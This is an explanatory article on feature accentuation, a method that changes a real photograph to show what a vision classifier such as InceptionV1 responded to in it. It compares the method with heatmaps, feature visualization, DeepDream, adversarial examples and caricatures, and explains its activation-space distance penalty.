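# Feature accentuation: changing a real image to show what a vision model responded to in it

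## Where a network looks and what it responds to

Feature accentuation is a technique for explaining how a computer vision model responds to a particular image. It alters a real photograph so that a chosen part of the model responds more strongly, while keeping the result close to the original. The changes are evidence of what the model responded to in the original. *Feature Accentuation* (Hamblin, Fel and colleagues, 2024) presents the technique as an intermediary between two older kinds of explanation: heatmaps, which mark the regions of an image that matter, and synthetic images, which show what a part of the model responds to in general. It is meant to supply what each of these leaves out.

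### Layers, activations and logits

An image classifier sorts images into a fixed list of categories. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described one such classifier, InceptionV1, under the name GoogLeNet. It set the state of the art in that year's ImageNet competition, where networks had to assign photographs to 1,000 classes, some of them as similar as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. InceptionV1 is old and small by present standards, but it became a standard choice for studying the insides of vision models, partly because its internal units seem unusually easy to interpret.

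A photograph enters InceptionV1 as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. These pass through 22 layers with weights, which are numbers set during training. A typical layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, replaces negative sums with zero and passes on the results, called its activations. Around the middle of the network, a layer's activations form a block of 14 × 14 positions by 512 channels. A channel is one detector that the network applies at every position in the image, and a unit (or neuron) is one channel at one position. Early layers respond to edges and later ones to more complicated shapes and parts of objects, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and colleagues, 2018) illustrated on this network.

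The last layer produces 1,000 numbers called logits, one for each class. A logit is a raw score that can be read as the amount of evidence for its class. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With only three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities would be about 87%, 12% and 2%.

Researchers who want to explain a classification usually work with the logit rather than the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explained in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that a class can become more probable merely because the logits of other classes fall. If the second and third logits in the example fell to 0, the probability of the first class would rise from 87% to nearly 99% with no change in its own logit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) also got better pictures from logits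 in *Feature Visualization*, but they were less sure why and suggested that it may simply be harder to optimize through the softmax.

### Features as directions

A researcher may want to explain a logit, but might equally be curious about a unit deep inside the network, a whole channel, or several units acting together. One definition covers all of these. Write f_ℓ(x) for the list of activations that layer ℓ produces for the image x. A feature is a direction v in the space of such lists, and Hamblin and colleagues define the feature response as the dot product of the two:

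f_v(x) = f_ℓ(x) · v

To compute the response, we multiply the layer's activations by the matching entries of v and add the products. Suppose a layer has just three units and a photograph produces the activations (4, 1, 2). For the direction v = (0.5, −1, 1), the response is 0.5 × 4 − 1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. Another photograph, with activations (1, 3, 2), gives 0.5 − 3 + 2 = −0.5, so this feature responds positively to the first photograph and slightly negatively to the second. The direction (0, 1, 0) picks out only the middle unit, so its responses to the two photographs are 1 and 3. A class logit is also a response of this kind, where ℓ is the last layer and v has a 1 in the position for that class and zeros everywhere else.

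Being able to choose any direction matters because a single unit does not always stand for a single idea. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert added a unit that responds to black-and-white images to one that responds to mosaics, and the combined direction produced a black-and-white mosaic. They found that even random directions often look interpretable, though less often than single units. They also conceded that they had almost no idea how to pick out the meaningful directions.

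Every step from the pixels to the response is ordinary arithmetic, so calculus gives the rate at which f_v(x) would change if any one of the 150,528 input numbers rose a little. The full list of these rates is the gradient. Simonyan and colleagues used it in two ways in the same paper. They looked at the size of its entries to find the pixels that matter most in a given image. They also performed gradient ascent on an image, repeatedly adding a small multiple of the gradient to the image and recomputing the gradient, so that the response rose a little at each step. Gradient ascent changes the image while the weights stay fixed, whereas training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights while the images stay fixed.

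### Attribution maps

The first use of the gradient produces attribution maps, also known as saliency maps. These are heatmaps that show which regions of an image a response depended on most. People often loosely describe them as showing where the network "looks", although every pixel enters the computation.

The simplest way to find where a network looks needs no calculus. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered one portion of an image after another and recorded how the classifier's output changed. If the score for "dog" drops sharply when a grey square hides the dog's face, the face mattered. Simonyan and colleagues instead used a single backward pass through the network to calculate how quickly the class score changes with each of a pixel's three colour values. They made a map by assigning each pixel the largest of its three rates, ignoring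 sign.

Grad-CAM, one of the most familiar methods, works with channels instead of pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from a class logit and the channels A_k of the network's last convolutional layer (the last one that still keeps track of positions in the image). For each channel they average the gradient of the logit over all positions, which yields a weight α_k for how much that channel counts towards the class. Then they add up the channels with those weights and set negative values to zero:

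map = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k)

The resulting map is a coarse grid, 14 × 14 in the networks used, stretched to cover the photograph. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog.

This is a local account of the model, since it concerns one response to one image. It shows where the evidence lay but very little about what the evidence was, because the formula sums over all the channels, so the contributions of different detectors at each position are added into one number. If two channels have weights 1 and 2, a position with activations 4 and 0 gets a heat of 4, and so does a position with activations 0 and 2, although a different detector fired there. Olah and colleagues raised the same complaint about saliency maps in general.

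Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty in their own example, where the heatmap locates the cat but doesn't make clear why the network classifies it as a *tiger* cat. They therefore multiplied the coarse heatmap by a much finer pixel-level map, which brings out the cat's stripes, pointy ears and eyes. This helps when a person can name the important details at a glance. But the result still shows only which pixels are emphasised, and the viewer has to decide that the emphasis means the stripes and not, say, the colour of the fur between them.

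Attribution maps have other problems. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that a saliency method can produce nearly the same map for a trained model and for the same model with randomized weights. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) cites this result as a warning against trusting a map just because it looks right. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of attempts to adapt the method to a newer family of networks, found that outputs that all look like heatmaps do not necessarily explain the same object.

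Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), reports that attribution methods helped people spot biases in simple settings but were ineffective in complex ones. Fel offers two hypotheses. One is that the heatmaps these methods produce show where a model looks but not what it responds to there. The other is that models may reason too differently from people for any heatmap to help.

Some recent work tries to show what a network responds to by attaching concepts to the map. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automatically extracts a set of concepts for each class and maps where each one appears in the image. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas and Nair, 2026) starts with a concept that the user supplies, finds it in a set of images, masks it out and measures how the model's output changes. This second method doesn't need access to the model's weights, but it only tests concepts somebody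 thought to ask about, which is a problem when the feature has no name.

### Feature visualization

The second use of the gradient is feature visualization, which starts from random noise instead of a photograph. A researcher runs gradient ascent on a feature response until the noise becomes a picture that excites the feature strongly. Without constraints, this tends to produce high-frequency patterns that activate the network strongly but mean nothing to a person, so practitioners add constraints that favour more natural images. In an early version, Simonyan and colleagues generated a picture of a class by starting from a blank image and maximizing the class score minus a penalty on the size of the pixel values.

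Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that optimization separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them. If every photograph that excites a unit shows a dog on grass, we can't tell from the photographs alone whether it responds to the dog or the grass. An image optimized from noise to excite the unit should contain grass only if grass raises the response.

The account is global, meaning that it describes the feature itself and not its response to a particular image. Simonyan and colleagues noted from the start that their class pictures were not specific to any one image. This is useful for cataloguing what a network contains, but less so for explaining why a feature responded to a given photograph, because optimization usually produces one extreme example and a feature may respond to many different things.

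A unit that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert examined in InceptionV1 shows how misleading an optimized image can be. Plain optimization produced an image with eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When they optimized several images together and rewarded them for differing from one another, some had no eyes, but all of them shared the texture of fur. A real image of a spoon also activated the unit because the spoon's colour and texture resembled dog fur. A picture of a dog's head would not have explained that response.

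The set of varied images does better, but requiring the images to differ can add irrelevant details, and none of them is connected to the spoon. Other units respond to odder mixtures, such as one in a later layer that produced cats, foxes and cars. Some evidence from experiments with human participants also suggests that people learn more about a unit from real images that excite it than from synthetic ones.

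### An iguana and several logits

Hamblin and colleagues illustrate both gaps with a photograph of an iguana. Given this photograph, InceptionV1 produces high values for several of its 1,000 class logits, which is possible because each logit is a separate score and many of the classes resemble one another. Each of these responses needs explaining, and each may have its own cause in the picture.

Heatmaps for these logits highlight the important regions of the photograph but don't show what each logit responded to there. Elsewhere, the paper uses the logit for terrapin, a kind of turtle, with an image of an iguana. If that logit's heatmap highlighted the iguana's neck, the logit might be responding to the scales, the folds of skin, the colour, or the outline of the head against the background, and the heatmap could look the same in each case.

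The class visualizations, by contrast, give each logit its own synthetic picture. That picture may well show what a typical member of the class looks like to the network, but it is hard to relate to the iguana. A visualization of "terrapin" would presumably contain something like a shell, which an iguana lacks, so the viewer must guess which of the other details apply to the iguana.

Showing the two kinds of explanation side by side helps somewhat. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, Olah and colleagues listed the detectors that fired at a given position and put a feature visualization next to each, so a reader could see that something like a "floppy ear" detector was active at the ear. But each detector's visualization is the same for every photograph in which it fires, so a detector that responded to the spoon would still be shown with a dog's head.

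The remaining question is what in a particular image a particular feature responded to. It is most pressing when a model gets an image wrong, because the general picture of the wrongly predicted class is then least likely to resemble anything in the photograph. Hamblin and colleagues proposed feature accentuation to answer this question. The method runs gradient ascent from the photograph instead of from noise, with a penalty that keeps the result close to the original. The iguana photograph then yields a different picture for each logit, each still recognizable as the same photograph. If the method works, the details it strengthens are the ones that raised that logit.

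## What goes wrong when gradient ascent starts from a photograph

Researchers were running gradient ascent from photographs about ten years before feature accentuation, but the results usually explained little about the photograph itself. In *Feature Accentuation*, Hamblin and colleagues describe two typical outcomes on ordinary classifiers. If nothing keeps the image near the original, new objects and textures appear all over it, and DeepDream is the best-known example. If a constraint keeps the image very close to the original, the feature response rises but the picture looks the same. Adversarial examples are the best-known case of this.

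### DeepDream

In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) tried to visualize what each layer of a network detects by giving the network a photograph, picking a layer, and changing the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer had detected. This creates a feedback loop. If part of a cloud looks slightly like a bird, the change makes it look more like one, the bird detectors respond more strongly at the next step, and eventually a detailed bird appears in the sky.

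Two weeks later they released their code as a notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, which shows what causes the loop. The objective is the L2 norm of the layer's activations, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. To increase it, the code pushes each activation in proportion to its current size, so a detector with an activation of 4 gets four times the push of a detector with an activation of 1, and a detector at 0 gets none. In terms of the feature response f_v(x), the direction v is the layer's current list of activations, which the code recomputes at every step. A detector that was inactive for the original photograph can therefore be amplified as soon as a change to the image activates it.

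A single step works like this:

- The code shifts the image by a random amount, up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically.
- It runs the image through InceptionV1 up to a middle layer and calculates the gradient with respect to the pixels.
- It rescales the gradient so that the average colour value will change by 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 255, and adds the result to the image.
- It undoes the shift and cuts off any values that have left the valid range.

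The code takes ten such steps at each of four sizes, starting with a small copy of the photograph. Between sizes, it enlarges the added detail by a factor of 1.4 and adds it to a larger copy of the photograph. For a photograph 1,024 pixels wide, the smallest copy is about 373 pixels wide, so a shape that forms there ends up almost three times as wide in the final picture. If all forty steps pushed in the same direction, they could move the average colour value by as much as 60 levels out of 255, and the objective does not penalize distance from the photograph.

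Gradient ascent on lower layers produces strokes and simple ornamental patterns, while higher layers produce complicated shapes and whole objects. The photograph also has some influence on what appears. Horizons tend to fill with towers and pagodas, and birds and insects appear among leaves. But much of the content comes from the training data. Mordvintsev and colleagues trained one of their networks mostly on pictures of animals, and it turned clouds into animals, including hybrids such as a "Pig-Snail" and a "Camel-Bird".

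The influence of the photograph also fades if the process continues. The notebook includes a loop that runs the procedure on its own output 100 times, zooming in by 5% each time. After some repetitions, random noise would have worked just as well as the photograph as a starting point. Some patterns appear more often than others, whatever the input.

Mordvintsev and colleagues used these pictures to get a rough sense of how abstract a layer's features are. Starting from noise, they also found that one network's images of dumbbells always included a muscular arm, perhaps because its training photographs never showed a dumbbell alone. But the pictures are a poor guide to why the network responded as it did to a particular photograph. The feedback loop can turn either a faint or a strong response into a detailed bird, so the final picture doesn't show how much the original cloud resembled a bird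 to the network.

Amplifying a single feature instead of a whole layer makes the objective more specific but doesn't stop changes from spreading across the image. A channel's total response can also rise in each empty patch of sky, so gradient ascent will generally change the sky unless the objective penalizes doing so.

### Changes too small to see

An obvious remedy is to penalize any change to the pixels. Unfortunately, it is possible to change a classifier's output enormously while barely altering the pixels at all. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered this when they looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a network assign it some chosen label l. Finding the exact answer is hard, so they approximated it by minimizing

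c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The loss is low when the network assigns the label l, and the number c determines how much the size of the change counts. Like feature accentuation, this objective rewards a chosen response and penalizes distance from the original image, although here the distance is in pixels.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" introduced the term adversarial examples for images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. For every network and every image tested, the paper reports an adversarial example that was very hard to distinguish from the original. In one demonstration, photographs that AlexNet, an early image classifier, had labelled correctly were altered so that it labelled all of them "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or less than two levels out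 of 255.

Random changes of this size have almost no effect. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced the accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation for this. Suppose that a class logit were just a weighted sum of the pixel values, with one weight for each value. A photograph for InceptionV1 has 150,528 values. An ordinary image file stores each of them in 8 bits, so the smallest possible change is 1/255 of the full range. Now raise a value by 1/255 wherever its weight is positive and lower it by 1/255 wherever its weight is negative. Every one of these changes increases the logit. If the average absolute weight is 0.01, the total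 increase is

150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

No pixel has changed by more than the smallest step the file can record, so a person would see no difference. But an increase of 5.9 in a logit is large. In the three-class example with logits of 5, 3 and 1, raising the last logit by that much would raise the probability of its class from about 2% to about 86%.

If each value can change by at most ε, the average absolute weight is m and there are n values, the logit can rise by εmn. This increase grows with the number of pixels even though the change to each pixel stays the same. A 10 × 10 thumbnail has only 300 values, so the same procedure would raise its logit by about 0.01.

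The formula also shows why random noise barely changes the logit. If we choose the direction of each change at random, about half the changes raise the logit and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. With 150,528 weights of size 0.01, the logit typically changes by only about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than when every change has the same sign as its weight.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same trick to work, since their designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. They tested this with a single-step method that calculates the gradient of the training loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and changes every pixel value by the same tiny amount in that direction. A step the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image was enough to change InceptionV1's classification of a photograph.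 The success of such a crude method is good evidence for their account, although it does not show that linearity is the only cause.

The same arithmetic shows why a penalty on pixel distance steers gradient ascent towards invisible changes. Szegedy and colleagues measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. By this measure, shifting all 150,528 values by 1/255 has a size of about 1.5, and it raises the logit in the example by 5.9. A visible change to a patch of 20 × 20 pixels, shifting each of its 1,200 values by a tenth of the full range, has a size of about 3.5 but raises the logit by only 1.2. The visible change is more than twice as large and has about a fifth of the effect, so the penalty favours small changes spread over the whole photograph.

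We can see the invisible change by magnifying it, as Szegedy and colleagues did when they displayed their changes at ten times actual strength, but that does not make it intelligible. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, a case where they could calculate the most damaging change exactly. Applying it at a quarter of the pixel range, a strength that is easy to see, raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Yet they remarked that a person would not readily recognize the pattern as related to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

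These patterns often carry over from one network to another, so they aren't meaningless noise. When Szegedy and colleagues gave adversarial digits made for one small classifier to others, the error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. Some images fooled networks trained on entirely different examples. An adversarial change may therefore reflect something that many networks learn, and it does raise the response of the network it was made for. But it doesn't explain that response to a person, who can't tell from the original and altered pictures what changed or why it mattered.

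### Caricatures

In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) made an early attempt to use exaggeration to study what a layer detects in a given photograph. They called the method caricaturization. It strengthens the features that already activate the network strongly, much as a cartoonist enlarges a politician's large nose.

They were building on DeepDream and on the gradient calculation behind Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps. Caricaturization starts from a photograph x₀ and takes its direction from the layer's activations for that photograph, with negative values set to zero:

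v = max(0, f_ℓ(x₀))

Gradient ascent then changes the image x to increase f_ℓ(x) · v / ‖v‖², where v is the original photograph's activations with negative values set to zero. If the photograph produces the activations (4, −1, 2), for example, v is (4, 0, 2) and the score is (16 + 0 + 4) / 20 = 1. The score always starts at 1. Raising the first activation from 4 to 6 increases it to 1.4, but raising the second has no effect, because that detector was inactive in the original and v stays fixed as the image changes. In DeepDream, by contrast, gradient ascent can also amplify detectors that become active along the way.

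Mahendran and Vedaldi also tried to keep the images natural. They reasoned that a classifier trained on natural images is essentially unspecified on other images, so its behaviour on bizarre inputs is of little interest. Since nobody can define exactly what makes an image natural, they used two simple penalties instead. One discourages extreme pixel values and the other sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses the fine, high-frequency patterns typical of adversarial changes. They also borrowed DeepDream's random shifts, which they found made the images crisper.

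They ran the method on several photographs, including one of a red fox, with a classifier called VGG-M. The earliest layers made the colours more saturated. The second convolutional layer exaggerated long, straight structures, the fourth exaggerated round ones, and the fifth exaggerated the fox's head. These changes are visible and relate to things in the photograph, and neither DeepDream nor adversarial examples reliably achieve both.

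The later layers gave worse results. VGG-M ends with fully connected layers, in which each unit combines information from the whole image. Caricatures from these layers contained mixtures of fox heads, several of them in the background where there had been no fox. One likely reason is that a convolutional layer's activations record where each detector fired, so a fox's head increases the score for v mainly where the fox already is. A fully connected layer's activations don't record location in this way, so another head elsewhere may increase the score too. The penalties don't prevent this because they measure how smooth the image is, not how far it has moved from x₀, so a smooth, well-formed fox head in the bushes adds little to them.

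Caricaturization also exaggerates everything that a layer detected, weighted by strength, so it can't isolate what a single feature, such as the terrapin logit, responded to in the iguana image. The evidence for it is thin, because Mahendran and Vedaldi assessed the caricatures only by looking at them. They did ask 13 people to judge the interpretability of a related technique, which reconstructs a photograph from its activations.

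### Requirements for a useful method

To explain a response, a method has to make changes that people can both see and recognize. The 3s and 7s show that a pattern can be easy to see and still be baffling.

The method also has to confine its changes to the content that the feature responded to, which may not be the main object in the photograph. If a "dog" logit depends partly on the grass, the grass should change, and a method that protected every background would hide this flaw in the model. The extra fox heads are a problem because they appear where the photograph had nothing like them, not because they are in the background.

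Finally, the changes should come from the model under study. A separate image generator could make almost any edit look natural, but we wouldn't know whether a convincing detail came from the classifier or the generator. Gradient ascent on an adversarially robust model, one trained to withstand small worst-case changes, largely avoids invisible changes, but the resulting picture explains the robust model and not the ordinary one. Hamblin and colleagues therefore use neither in *Feature Accentuation* and rely on constraints and on how the optimizer represents the image.

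A pixel penalty makes it hard to change the relevant object visibly while preserving the rest of the photograph. A strict penalty allows only changes nobody can see, and a looser one gives the optimizer more room to alter the background as well as the object. Adjusting the penalty's strength may not be enough, because a faint pattern across the whole sky can have a smaller pixel distance than a clear change to one small patch.

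## The accentuation objective and how closeness to the original is measured

Feature accentuation still penalizes distance from the original photograph, but it measures that distance between activations instead of pixels. At every step, the method runs both the altered image and the original through the early part of the network and compares their activations. A faint pattern across the sky can change many of these activations, so the penalty for it is much larger than it would be if the method compared pixels.

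### The definition

In Definition 2.1 of *Feature Accentuation*, Hamblin and colleagues write the objective as

z* = arg max_z [ f_v(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − λ ‖f_ℓ(τ(F⁻¹(z))) − f_ℓ(τ(x₀))‖ ]

Here x₀ is the seed image, the real photograph whose response we want to explain. The other symbols have the following meanings:

- z describes the changing image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. F is the Fourier transform, which turns an image into such a description, and F⁻¹ turns the description back into an image.
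- τ is an augmentation, meaning a random transformation such as a crop or added noise. The method draws new ones at every step.
- f_v gives the response of the feature under study.
- f_ℓ gives the activations of layer ℓ, the regularization layer.
- The double bars stand for the L2 distance, which is the L2 norm of the difference between the two lists of activations.
- λ is the regularization strength, the price in feature response of one unit of distance.

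If we write x for the current image F⁻¹(z), the quantity to maximize becomes easier to read:

f_v(τ(x)) − λ ‖f_ℓ(τ(x)) − f_ℓ(τ(x₀))‖

This is the feature response to the transformed image, minus λ times its distance in layer ℓ from the identically transformed seed image.

Ignoring the transformation, suppose the regularization layer has three units. Their activations are (2, 0, 1) for the seed image and (2, 3, 5) for an altered image, so the distance between the two is √(0 + 9 + 16) = 5. Suppose also that the alteration raises the feature response from 3 to 7. The seed image's distance from itself is 0, so its score is 3 for any value of λ. With λ = 0.5, the altered image scores 7 − 0.5 × 5 = 4.5, which is higher than the seed image's score. With λ = 1, it scores 7 − 5 = 2, which is lower.

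The optimization has to start from z₀ = F(x₀), because x = F⁻¹(z) then gives exactly the original photograph. The paper prints z₀ = F⁻¹(x₀), presumably by mistake. That would apply the inverse transform twice, so the optimization would start from the photograph rotated by 180 degrees.

The regularization layer does not have to be the layer that contains the feature, although the paper writes ℓ for both. In one experiment, Hamblin and colleagues accentuated single units in InceptionV1's mixed4e layer while measuring the distance in mixed3a, an earlier layer. InceptionV1 is a feedforward network, in which each layer receives input only from earlier layers, so changing the image can change the response in mixed4e only by changing the activations in mixed3a. Any change that raises the response therefore incurs some penalty, though some changes may raise it a lot for a small distance.

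The penalty uses the distance itself, not its square. If the distance were squared, the penalty for small changes would be tiny, only 0.01λ at a distance of 0.1, so some small change would nearly always improve the objective, however large λ was. With the unsquared distance, a change improves the objective only if it raises the response by more than λ per unit of distance. If no change does, the best image is the original photograph.

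### Why both images receive the same transformation

The augmentations make it harder for gradient ascent to produce patterns that activate the feature only when every pixel is in exactly the right place. But they would invalidate the distance measurement if the method applied them only to the altered image.

Suppose τ crops the picture to the iguana's head and enlarges it to full size. Comparing this crop with the whole photograph would give a large distance even if the image were unchanged. Gradient ascent would then tend to reduce the distance by altering the head so that layer ℓ responds to it more as it would to an entire iguana. At the next step, it might do the same to the tail.

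When both images receive the same crop, the distance starts at exactly zero and any later distance comes from the alterations. Hamblin and colleagues also add identical noise to both images, so the noise alone creates no distance. They say this matching distinguishes their method from previous work.

A simpler option would be to measure the response on transformed views of the image but compute the penalty by comparing the two full, untransformed images. The penalty would then apply to only one view, while the response was optimized over many. A change that barely affected layer ℓ in the full view might affect it strongly in an enlarged crop, and the penalty would not include that effect.

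### Stripes and greys

*Feature Accentuation* uses three simple images to show the problem with pixel distance. Two are uniform greys, one slightly lighter than the other, and the third has stripes that alternate between the two shades. For example, the greys could be 0.50 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, with stripes one pixel wide.

Let N be the number of values in each image. The two greys differ by 0.02 everywhere, so the distance between them is

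√(N × 0.02²) = 0.02√N

The striped image matches the darker grey in half of its values and differs by 0.02 in the other half. Its distance from the darker grey is therefore

√(N/2 × 0.02²) ≈ 0.014√N

and its distance from the lighter grey is the same. With InceptionV1's 150,528 input values, the greys are about 7.8 apart and the stripes are about 5.5 from each of them. By this measure the striped image lies between the greys. A person would be more likely to pick it as the odd one out, since we can often see faint stripes even when we couldn't tell two such greys apart.

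The simplest edge-detecting filter, which subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour, gives a different result. Its output is zero everywhere for both grey images, so the distance between them is zero. For the striped image, the output alternates between 0.02 and −0.02, so the distance from either grey image is about 0.02√N.

A real layer also has channels that respond to overall brightness or colour, so the greys would not become identical. Adding a second filter that averages each pixel with its neighbour gives 0.50 and 0.52 for the greys and 0.51 for the stripes. With both filters, the greys are 0.02√N apart and the stripes are slightly further from each grey, at √(0.01² + 0.02²)√N ≈ 0.022√N. If the network weights the edge filter three times as heavily, the distance from the stripes to each grey grows to about 0.061√N, three times the distance between the greys. Hamblin and colleagues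 found that the striped image was far from both greys in the early layers of a network.

Pixel distance fails here because it depends on the size of each change but not on how the changes are arranged. Shifting the stripes sideways by one pixel, for example, changes every value by 0.02, so the distance is as large as between the two greys, even though the picture looks the same. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, attribute this problem to the assumption that pixels are independent. Their standard example is blur, which people notice easily but which changes the pixel distance very little.

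The choice of distance affects which changes gradient ascent will make. Suppose that the optimizer can make just one of two changes to the iguana photograph, each of which raises the terrapin logit by 4. It can add a faint pattern to the whole background or deepen the folds of skin on the neck. With invented but plausible distances and λ = 0.5, the two penalties reverse the ranking:

| Change | Pixel distance | Layer distance | Gain minus pixel penalty | Gain minus layer penalty |
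|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint background pattern | 2 | 20 | 3 | −6 |
| Deeper folds on the neck | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1.5 |

With the pixel penalty, the faint pattern scores better than the visible change to the neck. The layer penalty lowers the faint pattern's score below that of the unchanged image, so only the change to the neck improves the score.

The accentuated images behave in much the same way. Hamblin and colleagues mapped the absolute difference between each altered image and its original. With the pixel penalty, the background changes formed patterns. With the layer penalty, they were smooth, and the noticeable changes stayed near the relevant objects. The researchers believe this difference arises because edge detectors early in the network boost small differences between neighbouring pixels.

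This explains why faint patterns incur a large penalty, but it is less clear why the remaining changes should fall on the relevant object. The layer penalty applies equally to object and background. It penalizes stronger edges on the neck at the same rate as stronger edges in the bushes, so the neck changes more only if changes there raise the logit more.

### Early and late regularization layers

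*Feature Accentuation* compares accentuations of the same photograph with the distance from the original measured at different depths, from the pixels to one of the last blocks of InceptionV1. The pixel penalty produced subtle patterns spread over the whole image. Penalties at several early layers had similar effects to one another, strengthening details already in the photograph and leaving most of the rest alone. Penalties at late layers produced distortions and new features all over the image.

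The evidence for this ranking is visual. The best value of λ differs between layers, so Hamblin and colleagues made six versions for each layer, with λ between 0.05 and 10, and showed the most natural-looking one. This is fairer than using one λ throughout, but the comparison then shows which layers can produce natural-looking pictures, and those pictures might still be poor explanations.

Work on feature inversion, which reconstructs a photograph from its activations in a chosen layer, helps to explain why late layers perform badly. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, started from random noise and used gradient descent to minimize

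‖f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x₀)‖² / ‖f_ℓ(x₀)‖² + λR(x)

The fraction measures how far the activations are from those of the photograph, and R(x) penalizes unnatural images in much the same way as in caricaturization. Inversion starts with a large distance and reduces it toward zero. Feature accentuation borrows this comparison of activations, but it starts at zero distance and allows the distance to grow as long as the feature response rises enough to outweigh it.

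Mahendran and Vedaldi applied their method to every layer of a network closely modelled on AlexNet. They could recover a photograph almost perfectly from the first few layers. Reconstructions from all the convolutional layers were faithful, but grew fuzzier in the later ones. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers contained similar parts in different arrangements. For a photograph of a flamingo, they showed several copies of the bird or its parts at different positions and sizes.

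If a picture with several flamingos has nearly the same late activations as a picture with one, a penalty on changes in late activations does little to stop gradient ascent from adding flamingos. A penalty on changes in early activations would be much larger, because the extra birds' edges and colours would appear where the original had none.

Even these late reconstructions resembled the photograph partly because of the penalty R(x). When Mahendran and Vedaldi reduced its weight by a factor of 100 for the final layer, the average error in matching the activations fell from 8.5% to 5.3%, but the images barely resembled natural ones.

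Late layers still keep some of the image's details. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct images from activations. It recovered the colours and rough outlines of an image from high layers and even from the predicted class probabilities. The results probably differ because the second network learned what photographs usually look like and could use faint traces in the activations. The L2 distance gives these traces little weight, so changing an object's outline can add almost nothing to the penalty even when a late layer contains enough information to recover that outline.

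Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) give a more extreme example in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They took two unrelated photographs and altered the first until its activations in the second-to-last layer of a standard ResNet-50 classifier nearly matched those of the second. The altered image still looked almost identical to the first photograph, but by late distance it was far from the first and close to the second. A robust version of the network largely avoided this problem, because its activations matched only when the image itself had changed a great deal.

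People's ability to recognize such images also declines with depth. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes images synthesized from noise so that their activations at a chosen stage of a network matched those of a photograph. Participants sorted images made this way for ten vision models into 16 categories. Images matched at early stages remained recognizable, but recognition fell at later stages and was close to chance at the last ones. Many of the images from the last stages looked like noise, although the networks classified them just as they did the original photographs.

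These points support measuring distance in an early layer, but very early layers have the weakness of being closer to the pixels. Hamblin and colleagues used mixed3a for the InceptionV1 experiments whose settings they report. For AlexNet, VGG11, SqueezeNet and ResNet18, they used the activations about a quarter of the way through each network. They add that the best regularization layer seems to depend on which layer contains the feature, so a quarter of the depth is a reasonable first choice but not a general rule.

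### The sensitive region for λ

The penalty strength λ determines how far the picture can move from the photograph. The result looks the same as the original if λ is very large, and the same as it would with no penalty if λ is very small. *Feature Accentuation* calls the range between these extremes the sensitive region, where changing λ visibly changes the degree of accentuation.

We can find this region without looking at any pictures by using the distance in the regularization layer, ‖f_ℓ(x*) − f_ℓ(x₀)‖, where x* is the finished image:

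- Run the accentuation with a tiny λ, such as 10⁻⁶, and record the distance. This is the upper bound.
- Run it again with an enormous λ, such as 10⁶, and record the distance. This is the lower bound.
- Search for values of λ that give a distance between the two bounds.

If the bounds are 80 and 2, for example, a λ that gives a distance of 79 is probably too weak to matter, and one that gives 3 is probably too strong to permit visible changes. A distance of about 40 lies well inside the region. When Hamblin and colleagues accentuated the terrapin logit in the iguana photograph, the picture stopped changing at about the same values of λ where the distance levelled off.

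Repeating this search for every image would be slow, so Hamblin and colleagues tested whether it is necessary. Using InceptionV1 and VGG11, they accentuated 50 random images, each towards its second-highest logit, at many values of λ. They then rescaled the distances so that each image's bounds became 0 and 1. The two models needed clearly different values of λ, but the curves for different images in the same model were much more alike. A researcher can therefore usually choose λ once for a model and a layer and reuse it.

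The appropriate λ can be expected to differ between models because it has no natural scale. If one network's activations in the regularization layer are ten times as large as another's, the distances will be about ten times as large, and a λ ten times smaller will have the same effect. Similarly, doubling the direction v doubles every response without changing what the feature responds to, so λ must also double to produce the same picture.

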